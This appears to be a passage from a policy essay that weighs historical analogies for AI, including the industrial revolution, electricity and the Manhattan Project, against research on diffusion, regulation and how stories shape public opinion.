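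### Why the inventor may not win

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, makes a fuller historical argument that countries gain less from inventing a general purpose technology first, or from dominating the industry that makes it, than from spreading it through the whole economy. Ding supports this with the case of Japan. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024).

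The roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's cases. Britain led the Industrial Revolution because its mechanics and engineers brought machinery into many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in many industries. Japan later led in several electronics industries, while American companies used computers more widely.

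A short lead in invention matters little when adoption takes decades. Suppose one country invents a technology a year before its rival but takes 40 years to spread it through its economy, while the rival takes 25. If both spread it at a steady pace, the rival is ahead within three years of the first country's invention.

The speed of adoption depends mainly on what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. During the Industrial Revolution this meant evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant computer science degrees. He therefore recommends training ordinary engineers rather than racing to build the best model. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop these skills for AI.

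Drezner, a professor of international politics, objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technology will be general purpose, and politicians rarely plan for benefits that arrive decades later. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but less so of the advice, since engineers are useful even if the next great technology is something else.

The political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation. Japan had too few people for its economy to match America's, however well it used computers, whereas China could equal American output with a quarter of American income per person. Ding replies that he is comparing both size and efficiency, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached 71 per cent of American output and 85 per cent of American output per person. China's output is now about 65 per cent of America's, and it is further behind in efficiency.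 Kang and Ding may both be right about Japan, because a handful of cases cannot separate the effect of skills from that of population.

Wei and Solingen raise a harder question for Ding by asking whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, can replace workers and drive its own spread. If it can, a country with few engineers could adopt AI quickly, and access to the best models would matter more. Ding's advice is therefore strongest if AI remains a tool that skilled people have to apply.

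Before he wrote the book, Ding applied similar reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021). The paper observes that studies of military AI often treat it like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, even though people constantly compare AI with electricity. Electricity changed armed forces slowly and in many ways, including through radio, searchlights, submarines and higher factory output. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a rising power is unlikely to leap ahead with a few AI weapons.

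This undermines the case for a short race, but if the advantage goes to armed forces backed by strong civilian industry, countries that are behind may stay behind for decades. A government could accept Ding's whole argument and still see AI as a long contest.

### Action plans in Washington and Beijing

The United States AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". Its introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and also compares AI with the space race. These comparisons have different implications, because the space race had a finish line, which the United States crossed in 1969, and the Industrial Revolution did not. Germany and the United States industrialized later than Britain and overtook it in many industries.

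The measures in the plan fit both pictures. The Council describes rapid construction of data centres and changes to federal purchasing rules that would exclude AI systems with built-in ideological bias. But the plan also recommends centres where researchers and new companies can test AI tools and share the results, which is close to what Ding wants.

China's leaders refer to industrial revolutions without numbering them, which avoids arguments about whether the current one is the third or the fourth. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was an important driving force in a "new round" of technological revolution and industrial change. The phrase implies that there were earlier rounds and that China has another chance, which suits leaders who blame much of the country's past weakness on missing out on industrialization.

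Beijing's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Drezner contrasts the American spread of AI skills with China's "obsession with leading sectors", but the programme suggests that China is also trying to win by spreading the technology. It is unclear whether these targets will lead companies to use AI well, since officials can count installations much more easily than changes in how people work.

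### What AI companies ask for

People who build AI did much to popularise these comparisons. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made "AI is the new electricity" famous in a 2017 speech at Stanford. By January 2020, a search for the exact phrase returned about 37,000 results, according to Ding and Dafoe. The leaders of the largest AI companies have since made bigger comparisons and asked for quite different things.

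In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it was not confident this would go well. It used the comparison to argue for research on making AI safe. The company said that if the research showed this was too hard, it would try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

In September 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an "Intelligence Age" following the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. He wanted far more chips and energy, and warned that without them AI would be scarce and mostly a tool for the rich. In a February 2023 post, OpenAI had suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to train new models. The Council cites that post as evidence that the company aims to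 build artificial general intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, ninety years of industrial change would take nine. He added that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer.

The same comparison therefore came with requests for safety research, more data centres and more time. These companies have a financial interest in the comparison, since investors will pay more for a share in a second Industrial Revolution than in a better search engine, so their predictions about AI's importance are weak evidence. A company's request to slow down is more informative because it could cost the company money, though a limit that applied to everyone might also protect the companies already in front.

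### The power station and the lamp

People who compare AI with electricity often conclude that governments should regulate AI's uses and leave the underlying models alone. They argue that because electricity can run a hospital ventilator or an electric fence, the law should deal with ventilators and fences. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to intervene mainly after a model exists follows a similar logic.

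The history of electricity does not support such a sharp division. Governments have long set safety standards for wiring and appliances, but they also license power companies, control their prices and tell them how to run the grid. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board to reorganise generation. One could equally use the comparison to argue for close supervision of the few companies that supply everyone else.

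The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does both. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated almost only uses of AI. It would have banned a few, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposed strict rules on AI in areas such as hiring and policing. This approach depended on each system having an intended purpose, as European product-safety law generally does. A system that could answer questions, write code and translate had no single purpose, so it was unclear who had to comply.

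The member states' governments began adding provisions on "general purpose AI systems" in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The final law covers "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be built into many other products. Unlike the economists' definition of a general purpose technology, the law's definition does not require continued improvement or further inventions by users. The similar wording is therefore not evidence that lawmakers were following economic theory or thinking of electricity. The term seems to have come from the difficulty of assigning an intended purpose to systems with many uses.

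The makers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The makers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply before anyone has decided what to use the model for.

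Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's division between the makers of a technology and its users offers one reason for rules of this kind. If a thousand companies build products on a model with the same flaw, its maker can fix the flaw once, so that each company doesn't have to find it separately. But only the companies know whether a mistake would affect a restaurant menu or a cancer diagnosis. The comparison with electricity therefore gives some support both to regulating models and to regulating their uses, and the choice depends on who can find and fix each problem most easily.

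## Experiments on historical stories and analogies

A strategy document can show that officials told a story about the Industrial Revolution, but rarely whether they would have decided differently without it. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by giving a story to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not read it. No such experiment seems to be available for stories about the Industrial Revolution or electricity. The nearest evidence comes from tests of how long people remember stories and how they react to different accounts of AI.

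### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told online participants about three imaginary products, each with positive and negative reviews. Participants guessed how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. With no other information, the sensible guess was 50 per cent.

For one product, participants then read a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single review, such as one by Justin, who got stale sushi from a rude waiter and left annoyed. For the remaining product, they learned nothing more. They guessed immediately and again the next day, and a more accurate guess gave them a better chance of winning $30.

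At first, the statistics moved people's guesses by about 21 percentage points and the stories by 18. A day later, the statistics moved them by 6 points and the stories by 12, so statistics had lost 73 per cent of their effect and stories 33 per cent. When asked what they remembered, 61 per cent could say that they had read a story and whether it was favourable, but only 27 per cent could do the same for a statistic.

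Participants' first guesses were close to what the numbers justified, and they gave a single review slightly less weight than a sample of reviews. By the next day they were biased toward the single review, because they forgot the sample faster.

Graeber and his co-authors think stories stay in memory because their details keep people from confusing them with other memories. When participants imagined a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic affected their guesses for longer. The advantage of stories over statistics grew when people had to keep track of six products instead of one, and shrank when the stories resembled each other.

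Readers may therefore remember the factory owner who tore out the old shafts long after they forget that electricity added about half a percentage point a year to American growth. But the usual stories about steam, electricity and computers are quite similar, so readers may also mix them up.

The experiment used restaurant reviews, which differ greatly from industrial policy, and excluded anyone who wrote the information down. Officials work from written briefings, so they can look up a forgotten figure. Memory probably matters more when they decide which precedent to ask about. In a summary on the website of the Japanese research institute RIETI, the three economists advise presenting statistics shortly before a decision and relying on stories when the decision is further off.

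Correcting a story may not undo its effect. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) describes an experiment in which false claims kept influencing people after researchers had disproved them, particularly when the claims were told as emotional stories.

### Hopeful and gloomy accounts of AI

In autumn 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how the statements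 changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements moved opinion slightly in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to act. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, so raising the subject may have affected opinion in addition to the kind of story told.

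About two months later, 2,991 of these people answered another survey, and the differences between the groups had disappeared. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance often produces gaps of 2 or 3 points, so the survey could have missed a small lasting effect. It probably would have detected an effect as large as the pessimistic statement's initial one. But reading three paragraphs once is very different from hearing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution for years, as officials did.

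The effects of information about the past may last longer. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and job-seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. Some read that digital technologies create jobs as well as destroying them, and that a study of several countries had found no net job losses from robots. This reduced their worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to make the average reader less worried than about 56 per cent of those who hadn't read it. A follow-up survey found no rebound in worry.

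This text resembles the argument that history should calm people's fears about AI, because it describes what earlier machines did. Reading it reduced fears, but its effect on policy views varied. People who were already optimistic about technology wanted less government intervention, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their minds. A government could not count on a reassuring history to reduce the demand for regulation.

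The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and gave them forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060 (ScienceBlog, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. They had little effect on when people expected job losses or how much they supported measures such as retraining (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

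If a 34-year difference in an explicit forecast has so little effect, a historical lag may well have less, because people would have to work out a date from it themselves. A story might still have more effect than a bare date because people remember it, but that would need its own test.

Some researchers varied the comparison itself. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people supported AI more when a text presented it as social progress than when it presented AI as a Pandora's box. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers first tried out comparisons in interviews, including an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game to explain bias.

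How AI is described can also affect support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports that, among 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. But support for regulating AI is so broad that effects of a few points rarely turn a majority into a minority. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people rated even the less popular designs for regulation above the midpoint of the scale.

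A story's subject may matter more than its era. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk the least. On that evidence, a story about handloom weavers losing their work would probably move more voters than a chart of world output.

Officials' comparisons may not reach the public. *UK Compass*, a British study with recommendations for campaigners, found that politicians talk about AI as a journey, a race or a war, while the public talks about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The journey, the most common image among politicians, made up 2.3 per cent of the public's descriptions. If historical comparisons change policy, they probably do so mainly through the people who write it, but these experiments tested the public.

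### Another Munich, another electricity

When officials face something unfamiliar, they look for a past case that resembles it. They usually think of a vivid one with a well-known outcome, and they expect the same outcome again. This expectation is unreliable when the resemblance has little to do with the outcome. For example, AI resembles electricity in having many uses, but the American productivity surge of the 1920s had more specific causes than that. The laser also has many uses, and it set off no similar surge.

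In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May studied this kind of mistake in American foreign policy. They found officials seizing on one precedent, such as "another Munich" or "another Vietnam", and reasoning as if the past and present situations were the same. The economic historians Colvin and Fourie (2026) summarise the remedy in *Histories That Matter*. Officials should write down the similarities and differences, consider several precedents together, and ask what choices people in the past really had.

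The table does the first part for the slogan "AI is the new electricity".

| | Electricity | AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Light, power, communication | Writing, coding, research, advice | Alike: expect effects in many industries |
| What users must replace | Buildings and machinery | Software and procedures, sometimes staffing rules | Partly alike: the lag will vary by industry |
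| Help with its own adoption | None | Can write software, draft procedures and train staff | Different: the lag could be shorter |
| Reliability | Much the same current every time | Answers vary, and some are wrong | Different: checking could make the lag longer |
| Suppliers | Local networks, often without a rival | A few large companies that compete | Partly alike: some case for supervision, less for controlling prices |
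| Harms | Mostly local, such as shocks and fires | A flaw in one model can affect many products | Different: rules for each use may not be enough |

An official can now check what each conclusion depends on. The claim that AI will matter in many industries depends on its range of uses, and the comparison is good on that point. The claim that it will take forty years depends largely on how long factories last, where the comparison is weaker. Nothing in the table supports the claim that a boom will follow.

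The productivity revival that computers brought was short, and nuclear power never brought the new age that people announced in 1948. These precedents suggest that outcomes vary widely and that the electrical boom was one of the best.

Owners of steam-driven mills that still worked well had good reason to delay electrification, so an official who treats the whole delay as a mistake may push hospitals to replace systems that also still work well.

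The table doesn't show how much weight each line deserves, and someone who had already made up their mind could fill it with convenient similarities. But a critic can find a specific error more easily in a table than in a slogan.

### Mechanisms and properties

Colvin and Fourie build on this method and ask economic historians to start from a present problem and work backwards. A government worried about AI might ask what happens to workers when their trade disappears within ten years, then study hand-spinners and bootmakers, instead of starting by looking for lessons in the Industrial Revolution.

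They say anyone using a historical comparison should, at a minimum, explicitly compare similarities and differences, say which mechanism is supposed to carry over, consider rival comparisons, and be open about uncertainty and disagreement. By these standards, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers did well to print nine conflicting estimates of AI's effect, but it borrowed the idea of the Great Divergence from Pomeranz and left out the mechanism he gave for it.

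A comparison can be useful without meeting every standard. During the 2008 financial crisis, policymakers compared events with the Great Depression and concluded that they should stop banks collapsing, protect deposits and avoid tightening policy too soon. Colvin and Fourie think this probably made bolder action politically possible, though it also risked hiding important differences between the two crises. The mechanism, in which bank collapses spread to the rest of the economy, carried over fairly well.

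Giving officials better history does not ensure that they will use it. The British Treasury set up a Historical Section in 1965, which wrote memoranda for more than a decade. Its influence was patchy at best, and many officials saw its work as a burden. Colvin and Fourie have more hope for outside networks in which historians discuss current problems with policymakers. But when an official only wants a precedent for a decision already made, the standards are mainly useful to the official's critics.

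*AI is (not) the new*, a machine-learning workshop paper by three Google researchers (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026), divides comparisons more finely. They argue that people who compare AI with the printing press may be referring to how widely it spreads ideas, how it weakens old authorities or how fast it changes culture, and that each meaning suggests different rules. They propose that people making such comparisons specify the activity a technology affects, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the technical mechanism that puts the principle into practice.

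They then separate *structural* consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from *contingent* ones, which depend on what people do with it. For example, the printing press necessarily produced identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only because translators put religious texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the reformers.

Qadri and colleagues' main example is finding information. A library index points to a source, so the reader can check it. A language model produces an answer from patterns in its training data, without a record of where each part came from. They call this loss of sources structural and doubt that adding citations afterwards can repair it. For important uses, they suggest systems that answer only from retrieved sources.

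The same division applies to electricity. Its ability to travel along a wire and drive a small motor on each machine was structural. The productivity surge was contingent, since Britain electrified its factories without a comparable surge. A forecaster can apply a structural consequence to AI if AI has the same property, but would need separate evidence to apply a contingent one.

It is often hard to tell which features of a new technology are inherent and which result from people's choices. Qadri and colleagues admit that the opacity of AI systems might come from the mechanism or from companies' failure to invest in understanding them. The loss of sources is also debatable, since a system that quotes a passage and links to it lets readers check at least that passage. Engineers may settle some of these questions by building systems that work differently.

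### Comfort from the past

All of these remedies assume that careful comparison is better than none. In October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze objected in *Against historic normalization* that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually come back with a comforting story, in which fascism lost, the nuclear arms race stayed under control, and the West won the Cold War. They invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but say less about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

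Tooze's own example is the claim that the AI race is a new Manhattan Project. He thinks the two differ in their funding, since private fortunes and risky debt fund today's race. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Tooze's description fits some writers on industrial revolutions, though he does not discuss those revolutions himself. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a complete break and that societies eventually learned to govern each one. His examples include the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population. If the Black Death counts as a transition that society learned to govern, the argument gives little reassurance to people living through the next one. The historical record is also biased, because only societies that survived their disasters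 could write about them.

The story of the Industrial Revolution can also alarm people. ITIF complains that people use it to frighten workers, and UNDP uses it to warn poor countries. The effect depends largely on whether the storyteller stops at the early hardship or continues to the later gains. Schlott includes the higher living standards of later generations, which Engels, writing in 1845, could not describe.

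Colvin and Fourie had given the best reply to Tooze nine months earlier. They argued that policymakers use historical comparisons whether or not historians approve, so the choice is whether people examine those comparisons. Tooze in effect examines one when he explains how AI differs from the Manhattan Project, which is half of Neustadt and May's exercise of listing likenesses and differences.

That reply does not fully answer his point about novelty. People can list only the differences they think of, and they start from the features of the old case. Someone who starts with electricity is unlikely to ask what happens if the technology improves itself, because electric motors do not.

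Makrehchi's history is reassuring, and he expects AI to be governable in most respects, but he also thinks it carries extreme risks. He proposes five tests of whether AI still fits the historical pattern. One is whether laws, schools and labour markets can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic does not meet that condition, because people still direct the work, but it comes much closer than anything in the history of steam or electricity.
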